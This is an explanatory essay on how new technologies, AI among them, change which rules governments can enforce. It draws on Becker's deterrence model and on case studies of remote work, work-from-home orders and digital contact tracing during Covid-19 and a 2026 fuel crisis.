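# How new AI capabilities expand the set of policies governments can enforce

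## What makes a rule enforceable?

A government enforces a rule by finding and penalizing people who break it. This takes money, staff and information, and no government has enough of these to enforce every rule it might want. A government's enforceable set is the set of policies it could make most people follow with the resources it is able and willing to commit.

Technology changes which policies governments can enforce. A speed limit on a quiet road is hard to enforce when catching a driver takes an officer with a stopwatch, and much easier to enforce once a camera can read number plates. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments told whole populations to stay at home, traced infections through phones and checked electronically that people in quarantine stayed there. Some now use artificial intelligence (AI) for checks that once needed a human inspector. Whether the technology made such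 policies possible or merely accompanied them depends largely on the cost of enforcement, which economists have had a simple model of since the 1960s.

### The deterrence condition

To punish a breach, an authority has to notice it, identify the person responsible, decide the case and impose the penalty. The detection probability is the chance that the authority completes the first two steps for a given breach.

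The chance that a rule-breaker is penalised is the product of the chances of success at each step of enforcement. If inspectors notice half of all breaches and can identify the culprit in four cases out of five, the detection probability is 0.4. If half of those cases then collapse, for lack of evidence or because nobody collects the fine, a rule-breaker's chance of paying a fine is only 0.2. Good detection is wasted if the agency cannot follow it up. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose fraud-detection model correctly flagged firms that inspections confirmed did not exist. The follow-up was still late and inconsistent, because the department had no clear process for acting on what the model flagged.

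How high does the chance of punishment have to be? The standard answer comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else, and meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as murder. Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the money value of the punishment and p for the probability of conviction. The utility a person expects from offending is then

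p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

With probability p the offender keeps the gain less the penalty, and otherwise keeps all of it. For someone who treats a one-in-five risk of losing £500 as equivalent to losing £100, the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Set against a lawful alternative worth nothing extra, the rule deters that person when

p × f > Y

or, in words, when detection probability times penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. (Becker's p is the chance of conviction. It equals the detection probability only if every detected breach ends in a penalty, as the example below assumes.)

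Suppose a rule requires 100,000 people to stay at home, and each could make £100 a day by going out. The fine is £500. To deter them, the probability of detection must exceed 100/500, or 0.2. If each check covers one person picked at random and never misses a breach, the authority needs just over 20,000 checks a day. Sending an inspector to knock on the door at £30 a check would cost about £600,000 a day, or about £219 million a year. Automated checks at £0.30 each would reduce the cost to about £6,000 a day.

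These numbers are invented, but real inspections have similar costs. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) reports that in fiscal 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants for honest labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. This cost $1,272,000 before overhead, or roughly $100 an inspection at 1960s prices. Becker cites an official estimate that wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of US police spending. He also expected enforcement to get cheaper as technologies such as fingerprinting and "computer control" improved.

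The government could save the money without any new technology by raising the fine. At £50,000, the required detection probability falls to 0.002, and 200 door-knocks a day are enough. In theory, raising the fine a hundredfold has the same effect as cutting the price of a check a hundredfold. Becker's argument leads to this conclusion, and *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) shows that if people are indifferent to risk and the authority can choose the detection probability, the best fine is the largest one possible.

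In practice, higher fines can make up for a low chance of being caught only to a point. Many people do not have £50,000. Polinsky and Shavell add that very high fines impose a large risk on people who dislike risk, which itself reduces social welfare. Stigler objects that harsh penalties for small offences remove the reason not to commit larger ones, since a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000".

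*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) concludes from the research literature that the likelihood of punishment shapes behaviour most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, likewise finds far more support for likelihood than for severity, but he is less sure about speed because some people would rather get a prison term over with. That doubt matters less for the fines that automated systems tend to issue, since people generally prefer to pay a fine later. Raising fines therefore cannot reliably substitute for raising the probability of detection.

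Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, so a secret camera deters nobody until people learn about it. Polinsky and Shavell show that mistakes also weaken deterrence, whether they let off someone who broke the rule or punish someone who obeyed it, because a person who may be fined even while obeying has less reason to obey.

### Three ways technology enlarges the enforceable set

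Each quantity in the condition is something technology can change. The table reruns the example, altering one thing at a time.

| Change | Gain from breach | People covered | Detection probability must exceed | Checks a day | Cost per check | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 | £30 | £600,000 |
| Cheaper detection | £100 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 | £0.30 | £6,000 |
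| Cheaper compliance | £10 | 100,000 | 0.02 | 2,000 | £30 | £60,000 |
| Finer targeting | £100 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | £30 | £30,000 |

When most people think of technology and the state, they think of cheaper detection, and the cost of following a person's movements has fallen steeply. Cheaper detection makes evading a rule riskier without changing how burdensome the rule is.

Governments can also make a rule easier to enforce by reducing what people lose by obeying it, which requires no surveillance. Much of the gain from breaking a rule comes from avoiding that loss. Someone who loses a day's wages by staying at home gains £100 by going out, while someone who can do most of the same job from home gains perhaps £10. Becker's model allows for this, since better lawful options reduce the incentive to offend. Government payments can have the same effect as technology. *What Oxford experts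 learned from tracking every Covid policy in the world*, published by The Week and written by members of the Oxford University team that tracked the policies, cites some evidence that restrictions worked better where economic support was stronger.

Finer targeting lets governments replace blunt rules with narrow ones. Governments write blunt rules partly because they are easy to administer. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit, which is meant to ensure safe driving but also bans some safe driving at 67. If an authority can tell who is infectious, it can confine, say, 5,000 people instead of 100,000, and the other 95,000 have nothing to resent or evade. Governments moved some way in this direction during the pandemic. In *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2022) found that from 2021 most governments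 set different rules for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and the researchers split ten of their policy measures in two to record the difference. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) goes further and imagines AI letting regulators write rules of "fractal specificity".

The table overstates the advantage of finer targeting, however, because it leaves out the work of finding out which 5,000 people to confine. A narrow rule takes more information to apply. Polinsky and Shavell make a parallel point about legal liability. A court that must judge whether someone behaved reasonably needs to know much more than one that only has to measure the harm. Narrowing a rule reduces the number of checks, but deciding each case takes more work, which offsets some of the saving. Whether narrowing is worthwhile depends on how easily a government can sort people, and a vaccination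 record is much easier to check than an infection.

### Attempted, enforced, complied with, effective

A government attempts a policy when it adopts it, and enforces the policy when it looks for breaches and penalises them. People comply when they do what the rule requires, for whatever reason. The policy is effective when it achieves its intended result. People arguing about technology and state power often confuse these, and evidence that a government attempted a policy is by far the easiest to find.

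Hale and colleagues' tracker is an excellent record of what governments attempted, but it does not show how many people stayed at home. More than a hundred students, staff and alumni coded policies in nearly every country from news reports, government press releases and briefings. Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?*, which explains the best-known score built from these data, notes that the index records only how strict policies were, not whether they were appropriate or effective. Peru had restrictive policies and disease still rose, which the Oxford researchers writing for The Week tentatively attributed to compliance and trust.

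A party can also comply with a rule that has not changed its behavior, even when nobody enforces the rule. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) gives the example of Russia under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The treaty measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels, and the collapse of the Soviet economy had already reduced Russia's emissions far below that baseline. Even perfect compliance by Russia is therefore almost no evidence of what the treaty changed.

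A technology enlarged the set of enforceable policies only if it reduced an obstacle that was holding a policy back and more people obeyed that policy than otherwise would have. A government's adoption of the policy after the technology arrived is not enough to show this.

### Protection that no law provides

High enforcement costs are a nuisance, but they also protect people. Surden's essay describes "structural constraints", which are physical or technological barriers that limit conduct by making it harder. Some are deliberate, like a fence. Others, which he calls latent, were designed by nobody and exist only because of the current state of technology. For example, passers-by cannot see into a closed bag, so nobody has needed a law against looking.

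His main example is court records. A single case can generate hundreds or thousands of documents, and some contain social security numbers or details of a person's finances. The documents were public, but anyone looking for those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did, so the difficulty protected people about as well as a privacy law would have, until courts put searchable records online.

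When a practical barrier that protected privacy disappears, people may not notice the loss, because there is no vote or announcement as there would be if a legislature repealed a privacy law. Surden argues that the loss also tends to be abrupt, because the conduct rarely happens while it is expensive, and nothing else prevents it once the expense is gone. In 2007, he could give the example of secretly sequencing someone's DNA, which only the expense then prevented.

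Surden is writing about intrusion by anyone, but the argument fits governments especially well, since many legal powers were granted on the unstated assumption that officials could use them only occasionally. Bullock and colleagues give the example of rolling stops, where a driver slows at a stop sign without stopping. Human drivers do this all the time at empty junctions, and the ban lets police act in the rare case that matters. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall its "Full Self-Driving" software for doing the same. Because software makes every rolling stop visible to the regulator, it could enforce the same rule, with no change to its text, to a standard that Bullock and colleagues say people would find draconian if it applied to them.

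Effort and expense are crude safeguards, as Surden concedes, because they block harmless and useful conduct along with the harmful kind. The difficulty of getting at court files kept out historians as well as snoops. For any new technology, he advises asking which of these barriers it will lower, working out what they had been preventing, and deciding before the technology spreads whether a law should replace them.

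### Legibility, state capacity and the narrow corridor

An authority cannot notice a breach or identify a culprit without records. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term "legibility" for how far a government can see and record what people and firms do. He came to see state efforts to settle nomads as attempts to arrange the population in ways that simplified "taxation, conscription, and prevention of rebellion" (quoted in *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility*). The pre-modern state, he wrote, knew very little about its subjects' wealth, land or even identity. His book *Seeing Like a State* treats the cadastral map as the main remedy. This is a survey that numbers every plot of land and uses a register to link it to the owner who owes the tax.

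Legibility is an important part of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, but more of it does not always help. Alston and Carugati argue in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* that past some point surveillance erodes the trust that leads people to obey voluntarily, and that without that obedience a state must pay for many more checks. They also describe a ratchet in which each wave of information technology makes people more legible, while legal corrections arrive late and leave already collected data in place.

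Some historical evidence suggests that how easily a government can get information shapes the state. *AI and Leviathan* reports a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They compared places that railways and the telegraph reached at different times and found that the bureaucracy grew as monitoring became easier. The study concerns politicians monitoring their own officials rather than citizens, but a government that cannot supervise its inspectors will struggle to enforce rules on anyone else.

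In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) model state capacity as the outcome of a contest between the elite that controls the state and a society that can organise against it. The state ends up weak if society starts out much stronger, as in Montenegro, and despotic if the elite does, as in early modern Prussia. If they are evenly matched, as in Switzerland, each keeps building its strength to hold off the other, and the state ends up with the most capacity of the three, because an elite that has already won has little reason to keep investing. The "narrow corridor" is their term for the space between a state too weak to protect people and one too strong for them to resist.

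In the model, the same shock that increases state power can move a weak state into the corridor and a balanced one out of it. Whether easier enforcement is good for freedom therefore depends on where a country starts.

Bullock and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most mental tasks, could push societies out of the corridor on either side. Constant automated analysis of cameras and records could produce what they call a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. But individuals and companies could use the same tools to build impenetrable financial structures or invent synthetic identities, leaving an "absent Leviathan" that can no longer govern. They expect a "legibility arms race", which has a precedent in payments. Electronic payments made economic activity far easier for governments to see, and cryptocurrencies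 then gave money launderers new places to hide.

This is a theoretical forecast with no measurements behind it, and people who share the theory disagree about whether governments are more likely to become too strong or too weak. *AI and Leviathan* predicts that liberal governments will weaken relative to the rest of society, because constitutions limit what they may monitor and private firms adopt AI much faster. If that is right, a government could end up able to enforce fewer rules even as each check gets cheaper, because the people it checks have become harder to see.

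## Did remote work make lockdowns possible?

Remote work is the pandemic's main example of technology making a rule easier to obey. In the spring of 2020, governments across most of the world imposed lockdowns, closing schools and many businesses and telling people to stay at home except for approved reasons. Many office workers kept working by video call and had their shopping delivered. If governments would never have imposed lockdowns without these services, then ordinary consumer products made a new policy possible without any surveillance.

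### The argument from Zoom

Jay Bhattacharya, then a professor of health policy at Stanford, had co-written the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against lockdowns. In *Would the lockdowns have happened without Zoom?*, he asks why so many countries abandoned all at once what he describes as a century of experience with respiratory epidemics. He accepts that there were many causes but thinks people underrate the role of the technology.

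Bhattacharya argues that a long lockdown in the 2000s would have been miserable even for professionals. Many homes in rich countries had no broadband, Skype worked badly with more than two callers, and few restaurants other than pizza places delivered. By 2020 those problems had mostly gone, and about a third of American workers began working from home when the pandemic arrived. Bhattacharya calls these people the "laptop class". They are wealthier than average and overrepresented in the media, and once they had decided that staying at home was a virtue, governments found lockdown hard to resist. Lockdown was harder on other people. He cites research finding that low-skilled service workers in big US cities lost more hours of work than those in the countryside, because the professionals who had bought their services were no longer around.

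He uses the 2009 swine flu pandemic to show what happens without the technology. By his account, the World Health Organization's first published estimates put the death rate at more than 2 per cent of known cases, and 80 per cent of the eventual deaths were among people under 65. Local health officials in the US pushed to close schools, but most school districts refused.

Bhattacharya considers two other explanations for the milder response in 2009. The first is that Covid was far deadlier, but he says governments could not have known this so early in either pandemic. The second is that scientists in 2009 expected a vaccine soon, but he replies that it took almost nine months to roll one out at scale, much as it did with Covid. He concludes that Zoom and similar technologies had a significant role in the Covid lockdowns, and predicts that governments will lock down again when the next dangerous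 respiratory virus appears.

This argument is about why governments *attempted* lockdowns. Technology made lockdowns less of a burden for the people best placed to object, so fewer of them objected. It might also have made lockdowns easier to enforce, because fewer people had a reason to go out, but that is a separate claim and needs different evidence.

### How many jobs could move home

Bhattacharya takes his figure for the size of the laptop class from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who estimated in 2020 that 37 per cent of US jobs could plausibly be done at home. They used O*NET, a US database that describes what each occupation involves, to rule out every occupation that requires something that clearly cannot be done at home, such as operating heavy vehicles. They then used official employment counts to work out how many people held the remaining jobs.

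The 37 per cent estimate in "How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?" ignores many features that make working from home difficult but not impossible, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Bhattacharya describes it as the share of jobs that could move online "with minimal impact on job productivity", but the method can't show that productivity would hardly change.

The share of jobs that can be done from home is much lower in poorer countries. *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates it at about a third in advanced economies and a fifth in emerging and developing ones. Economics Observatory, a site where economists answer policy questions, cites research by Saltiel (2020) that used surveys from developing countries and also found home working to be rare there. Local surveys are useful because a classification of American jobs may not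 apply in countries where the same occupation involves different work. Economics Observatory also notes that although farming can't be done indoors, many people can do it at a safe distance from others.

These shares can go into the earlier example, where an authority had to check 20,000 of 100,000 people a day to make a stay-at-home rule stick. Suppose 37,000 of them can work from home, and so gain only £10 a day by going out instead of £100. The authority then needs to check 2 per cent of that group and 20 per cent of everyone else, which comes to about 13,300 checks. If only a fifth of people can work from home, it needs 16,400. (Both figures assume that the authority can tell which group a person belongs to.)

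On these invented numbers, remote work cuts the checks needed by a third in a rich country and by less than a fifth in a poorer one. That is useful, but few governments unable to carry out 20,000 checks a day could carry out 13,300. If Zoom was decisive, it was probably because of its political effects, as Bhattacharya argues, and not because it reduced the policing needed.

### Who stayed at home, and why

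People who could work from home stayed there more. *Social Distancing, Internet Access and Inequality* (Chiou and Tucker, 2020) used mobile device data to compare US regions by income and internet speed. High income combined with fast internet did more to keep households at home than state directives did. Telecommuting seems to have been the main reason, since the ability to shop online explained much less.

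This evidence partly supports Bhattacharya's argument and partly weakens it. Devices in regions with high incomes or fast internet were also more likely to stay at home after a state told people to, so the technology seems to have raised compliance. But if well-paid people with good internet were staying home largely by choice, the order itself had less effect. Richer regions also differ from poorer ones in ways unrelated to broadband, which may explain some of the effect.

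*My Home Is My Castle* (2021), by Jean-Victor Alipour, Harald Fadinger and Jan Schymik, compared German counties by the share of jobs that people could do remotely. Counties with a higher share had fewer Covid cases and fewer workers on subsidised short hours. The difference in infections was largest early in the pandemic and shrank once strict confinement rules began, because people in the other counties then stopped travelling too. Remote work was therefore partly a substitute for lockdown, which prevents fewer infections when many people already work from home.

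Goolsbee and Syverson, in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, found that US consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020 and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. They used phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. When they compared businesses in the same commuting zone but on opposite sides of a state or county line, with only one side under a shutdown order, they found that traffic had fallen sharply on both sides.

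The timing and pattern of the drop in customer traffic suggest that fear of infection caused it. Traffic began to fall before the orders came in, it fell further in counties with more Covid deaths, and customers moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When states repealed their orders, traffic recovered only modestly, by about as much as the orders had reduced it. The orders did shift customers from restaurants and bars to grocers.

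I would not read the 7-point figure as the total effect of government policy, because an order in one county can frighten people in the next, and people on both sides of a county line heard the same national warnings. The figure also measures visits to shops and restaurants, while remote work mainly affects trips to the office. US orders were mild by international standards, so we can learn little from the result about countries where police stopped people in the street. Still, the result makes it harder to credit Zoom with making *lockdowns* possible, because much of what people remember as lockdown in the US would have happened without a legal order.

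### Lockdowns before video calls

American cities closed down in 1918, when there was almost no remote work. Howard Markel and colleagues (2007) studied how 43 US cities responded to that year's influenza pandemic. All of them used at least one of three measures: closing schools, banning public gatherings, and isolating or quarantining the sick and their contacts. Thirty-four cities closed schools and banned gatherings at the same time, and cities that acted earlier tended to have fewer deaths.

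These closures were narrower than the lockdowns of 2020, however. Cities shut schools, theatres and churches, but they did not generally confine healthy people to their homes, and most people kept going to work. The closures were also short. Cities combined closed schools with bans on gatherings for a median of four weeks, and never for more than ten. So governments can close public life without modern technology, but the 1918 closures don't show whether governments then could have kept office workers at home for months.

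India fits Bhattacharya's argument less well. In March 2020 its government put more than a billion people under one of the world's strictest lockdowns with about four hours' notice, although only a small minority could work from home. Police enforced the order, sometimes with beatings, and huge numbers of migrant workers who had lost their pay set off on foot for their villages. Most people did not find the lockdown easy to obey, so ease of compliance cannot explain how the government was able to enforce it.

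Bhattacharya could reply that India has a laptop class too, and that his argument only requires an influential minority to be comfortable. He also says that the World Health Organization recommended lockdowns to poor countries, which would have given their governments a reason to act unrelated to remote work. The first reply is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to test. Every country had some well-connected professionals in 2020, so we can't learn what a government would have done without them by comparing countries in that year.

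Bhattacharya's argument therefore depends heavily on the comparison with 2009, which is weaker than it looks. He is right that early estimates of a new virus's severity are unreliable, but governments did not all decide in the first weeks. In 2009 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised schools with cases to close, then withdrew the advice within days as it became clear that most infections were mild. By the time most Western governments locked down in March 2020, they had watched hospitals in northern Italy run out of intensive care beds, so they knew much more about the danger than he allows.

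His answer on vaccines has a similar problem. A decision in April 2009 would depend on what officials expected then, and the nine months that the vaccine eventually took are weak evidence of their expectations. Manufacturers already made a new influenza vaccine every year, whereas in early 2020 nobody had ever licensed a coronavirus vaccine for people.

Other technologies also changed between the 2009 and 2020 pandemics. *Will the World Ever Be the Same After COVID-19?* (Fenwick, McCahery and Vermeulen, 2020) argues that social media, especially Twitter, played an essential role in triggering lockdowns. Experts used it to publish warnings directly while some newspapers were still comparing the virus to flu. On this account, social media would have spread alarm even if nobody could work from home. Smartphones and video calls spread over the same decade, so comparing 2009 with 2020 cannot separate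 the two explanations.

### Orders to work from home

Some governments went beyond closing offices and made remote work itself a legal duty. Four European examples show how they tried to enforce it.

| Country | Start | What the rule required | How the state checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | November 2020 | Home working wherever the job allowed it | From April 2021, employers declared each month how many staff could not work remotely |
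| Portugal | January 2021 | Home working wherever the job allowed it, with no need for employer and worker to agree | Large service companies sent the labour inspectorate a list of staff they needed on site |
| Germany | January 2021 | Employers had to offer home working for office jobs unless they had compelling operational reasons; from April, staff had to accept if they could | Authorities could ask employers for their reasons |
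| France | January 2022 | At least three days a week at home where the job allowed it | Inspectors could seek fines of up to €500 per worker, capped at €50,000 |

All four governments put most of the burden on employers, which is much cheaper than checking workers one by one. Inspectors can check a company with 200 office staff in a single visit, and the company already keeps records of who works there. It is harder to check whether a job can be done from home. An inspector can see that somebody is at a desk, but has to understand the job to know whether that person could do it elsewhere. Belgium and Portugal passed this assessment to employers, who had an interest in saying that their staff were needed on site.

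The French fine came too late for its effect to be tested, because the law that created it took effect in the last week of January 2022 and the three-day rule lapsed on 2 February.

The Hans Böckler Foundation, a research body linked to the trade unions, surveyed how many people in Germany worked mainly or only from home. The share rose from 14 per cent in November 2020 to 24 per cent in late January 2021, just as the duty on employers began. Much of that rise must have come from the winter lockdown and the public pressure on companies before the rule took effect. The share had been 27 per cent in April 2020, when employers had no such duty. Alipour and colleagues estimated that 56 per cent of German jobs could be done at least partly from home, so much of the potential went unused even at these peaks.

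### Remote work to save fuel

During the pandemic, fear of infection and government orders both gave people reason to stay home, which makes it hard to tell what the orders achieved. In 2026 governments ordered remote work because of a disruption to oil supplies, which gave individual workers much less reason to stay home than the virus had. War in the Middle East, which began on 28 February, had cut oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and caused what the IEA calls the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

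*Work from Home (WfH)* (2026), a brief from the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, traces telework to the energy crises of the 1970s, when researchers proposed it as a fuel-saving alternative to commuting. Governments at the time used blunter measures. The IEA notes that in 1973 France lowered its speed limits and Italy introduced car-free Sundays. Half a century later, administrative orders to keep office staff at home had become ordinary.

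Most governments gave that order only to their own employees. On 10 March, Thailand told civil servants to work from home for the duration of the crisis (Fortune, 2026). Indonesia chose Fridays for its public-sector staff, and Myanmar chose Wednesdays (Feingold, *Middle East war*, 2026). *Malaysia civil servants to work from home amid fuel crisis, says PM* (AFP, 2026) describes a similar policy that also covered government-linked companies. A government can instruct its own staff without inspectors or fines, so these cases are weak evidence of what it could make everyone else do.

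Egypt tried to go further. The Prime Minister's *Decree No. 982 of the year 2026* (2026) required listed organisations to have all their staff work remotely every Sunday in April, unless this harmed the flow of work. *Prime Minister Issues Decree On Weekly Sunday Remote Work Policy Implementation* (El Abd, 2026) lists the sectors the decree covered, such as information technology, finance and marketing, along with administrative staff elsewhere. Healthcare, transport, factories and schools were exempt. Labour offices had to check that employers complied and report to the minister every Thursday.

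The decree set no explicit penalty, so in Becker's terms the government had arranged to detect breaches but left the fine at zero. El Abd thinks that employers who ignored the rule could still face regulatory action. Reluctant employers could also cite the exception for the flow of work. Egypt Independent reported that the government left private companies to study which of their roles were suitable. The cabinet extended the scheme repeatedly and ended it on 30 September, according to CairoScene's *Egypt's Cabinet Ends Sunday Work From Home System* (2026).

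Pakistan's order of 9 March also applied to private companies. S&P Global's *Pakistan unveils measures to curb fuel use as prices surge* (2026) reports that half of all staff outside essential services were to work from home, and that offices other than banks would open four days a week. PIDE interviewed officials in Islamabad about how the order was working. One former official recalled phoning staff during working hours in the Covid period and hearing that they were at the bazaar. A university employee was saving 2,500 rupees a week on fuel, while someone at the finance ministry said office fuel costs had not gone down.

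The man at the bazaar shows how a worker can comply with a remote-work order and still defeat its purpose. He is away from the office, as the rule requires, but he may be burning as much petrol as he would commuting. Myanmar's government anticipated this. The Nation Thailand's *Myanmar orders Wednesday work-from-home for state officials* (2026) reports that it banned state employees from using vehicles for personal travel on their days at home. Checking whether employees follow that ban is much harder than checking whether they are at the office.

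Even with full compliance, the savings would be small. The IEA estimates that three extra remote days a week, for everyone whose job allows it, would cut the oil used by a country's cars by 2 to 6 per cent. If the saving is proportional, one day a week would cut it by roughly 1 to 2 per cent. Asia News Network's *Indonesian civil servants to work from home once a week* reports that Indonesia's finance minister gave a preliminary estimate of a saving of around 20 per cent on fuel purchases. That might be right for the commutes of the staff involved, who would stay home one day in five, but it is far too high for a whole country.

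Governments have also used work-from-home orders outside lockdowns. Delhi's government told half of its own staff to work from home during severe smog in November 2024. It used home working again during the fuel crisis and ended it in July 2026 once supplies had recovered, as Rajput (2026) reported in *दिल्ली सरकार का बड़ा फैसला*. In October, government agencies in Riyadh told employees to stay at home because Yemen's Houthis were attacking the city, according to CNA's *Government staff in Saudi capital told to work from home* (2026).

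### Possible, or only easier?

Lockdowns were possible without remote work. India enforced one on a population that mostly could not work from home, and American cities closed schools and theatres a century before video calls were common. Remote work technology did make possible the narrower policy of sending office workers home while they keep working, which governments now use for purposes unrelated to disease.

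Remote work clearly made lockdowns easier to bear for people with suitable jobs, and the evidence from mobile devices suggests that those people complied more as a result. It may also have made lockdowns longer, but that is less certain. The contrast between four weeks in 1918 and the repeated closures of 2020 and 2021 fits the idea, since a government can keep offices empty for much longer if the work still gets done. But Bhattacharya's own example of Uganda counts against it. Uganda kept its schools closed until 2022, though few of its children could take lessons online, and he reports that 4.5 million of them were lost from the education system. A government can prolong a closure without the technology if the people harmed have little power to object.

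His political claim is plausible but largely untested. A good test would compare places with similar numbers of deaths and check whether those with more remote jobs locked down sooner or for longer. Chiou and Tucker, and Goolsbee and Syverson, measured how people behaved once the pandemic had begun, so their results don't explain why governments chose the rules they did.

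## What did contact tracing by phone achieve?

A lockdown confines everyone because the government cannot tell who is infected. With contact tracing, health officials tell only the people who have been near a known case to quarantine, and most of the work is in finding those people.

Finding an infected person's contacts by interview is slow. *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study from Singapore, reports that human tracers identified an average of 36 contacts per case and needed about 12 hours to trace each case. At 3,000 new cases a day, tracing would take 4,500 people working full time. Patients also forget whom they met and cannot name strangers they sat near on a bus.

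In 2020 dozens of governments tried digital contact tracing, which uses phone or other electronic data to find people who were near an infected person. The systems differed in how much the state learned and what it could make people do.

### Location and payment records

After an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that health officials could obtain a patient's phone location and card payments without consent. In March 2020 it launched software that combined these records. An investigator entered a confirmed case and requested the data. Once the police had approved the request for location data, phone companies sent a list of the masts the phone had connected to over the previous two weeks. Card companies sent a list of the places where the patient had paid. The software plotted both on a map, and the investigator interviewed the patient to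 fill in the gaps.

Even in a city, a mast record locates a phone only to within a few hundred metres. A card payment identifies the restaurant, but often only one person in a group pays. In June 2020 the government added an entry log, KI-Pass, to record the others. Visitors showed a QR code at the door (Gong, Moon and Jung, *Perceived usefulness of COVID-19 tools for contact tracing among contact tracers*, 2022). The company that issued the code kept their names and phone numbers, while a public agency kept the venue and time. Health officials combined the two only if an infected person had visited the venue.

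The South Korean government thus learned patients' movements in detail and could identify many of the people who had been near them. It could order those people to isolate and prosecute patients who lied to investigators.

Israel assigned contact tracing to its domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, which already had access to the country's phone location data. Nobody had to install anything or agree to take part. From March 2020 the Health Ministry sent the agency details of confirmed patients. The Shin Bet retraced their movements over the previous 10 to 14 days and looked for phones that had been within two metres of theirs for at least 15 minutes. The ministry then texted the phones' owners. According to *Fear of panoptic surveillance*, quarantine was mandatory for anyone the agency identified. Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works* calls the programme "an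 extreme approach" at odds with that of other democracies.

### Bluetooth logs that officials could read

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020, and Australia followed with COVIDSafe in April. Phones running either app exchanged coded identifiers over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, whenever they came near each other. Each phone logged the codes it received, the time, and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. A user who tested positive uploaded the log to a central database. Officials could then convert the codes into phone numbers and call the contacts.

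With this design, the state learned who had been near a patient, when, and for how long, but not where. It learned nothing about meetings between people who never caught the virus, because their logs stayed on their phones.

Singapore used much more compulsion than Australia. Australia made it a crime to force anyone to install COVIDSafe or upload a log, although contacts confirmed by health staff still had to quarantine. Singapore could prosecute patients who refused to help contact tracers, and in 2021 it required people to use TraceTogether, on a phone or a small wearable token, to enter shops and workplaces. Singapore's police could also obtain TraceTogether data.

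### Exposure notification

In exposure notification, the matching happens on people's phones, and the authorities do not learn who met whom. Apple and Google built a system for this into their phone software in the spring of 2020, and many governments based their national apps on it, under terms the two companies set.

Each phone generates a new secret key every day and uses it to produce random-looking codes, switching to a new code every 10 to 20 minutes. The phone broadcasts its current code over Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives from others. If a user tests positive and consents, their phone uploads its recent daily keys, but not the codes it has received. Other phones regularly download the newly uploaded keys, work out the codes those keys produced, and compare them with the codes they have received. If a phone finds a match and the contact was close and long enough, it displays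 an alert.

The central server held keys from infected people but no information about their contacts. Health authorities could count alerts, but they could not call the people who received them or check whether they stayed at home. From September 2020, people in England could be fined for ignoring a quarantine instruction from a human tracer, but the law did not cover alerts from the app. In Becker's terms, the probability of detection was zero, so no fine would have deterred anyone, however large.

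### Why uptake counts twice

A Bluetooth app records a meeting only if both people are running it. If 60 per cent of the population runs the app, and patients are no more or less likely than others to have contacts who run it, the app covers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36 per cent of contacts. Halving uptake to 30 per cent cuts coverage by three-quarters, to 9 per cent.

About 28 per cent of people in England and Wales regularly used the NHS COVID-19 app, which ran on the Apple and Google system. The app could log a contact only if both people used it, so if users mixed at random, it covered just under 8 per cent of contacts (28 per cent squared). Patients also had to consent before their phones could alert anyone, and if half of them did, coverage would fall to about 4 per cent. Actual coverage was probably somewhat higher, because people who install such an app tend to spend time with others who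 do.

Location records also require both people to carry a phone, but almost everyone does. Gong and colleagues put smartphone use among South Korean adults at 94.7 per cent in 2021, so the chance that two randomly chosen adults both used one was about 90 per cent. A government that could use existing records therefore started with far more coverage than one that had to persuade people to install an app.

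Leng, Hill and colleagues (2022) point out in *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact* that an app's effect on infections depends on both the share of contacts it notifies and the chance that they then quarantine.

### How many cases did the NHS app prevent?

The NHS app has the most detailed evaluation of any tracing app. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated in two ways how many cases the app prevented between its launch on 24 September 2020 and the end of that year.

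Their model multiplies five quantities:

- the number of alerts, about 1.7 million
- the share of alerted people who were infected, about 6 per cent
- the share of their onward infections that quarantine could still prevent when the alert arrived
- how well they kept to quarantine
- the number of cases that would have followed from each of them, directly or through other people

The result was 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000.

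The researchers could measure the first two quantities fairly well, but they were much less certain about how people behaved after an alert. In one set of British surveys, 11 per cent of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while in another more than 80 per cent said so. Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine was 61 per cent effective overall.

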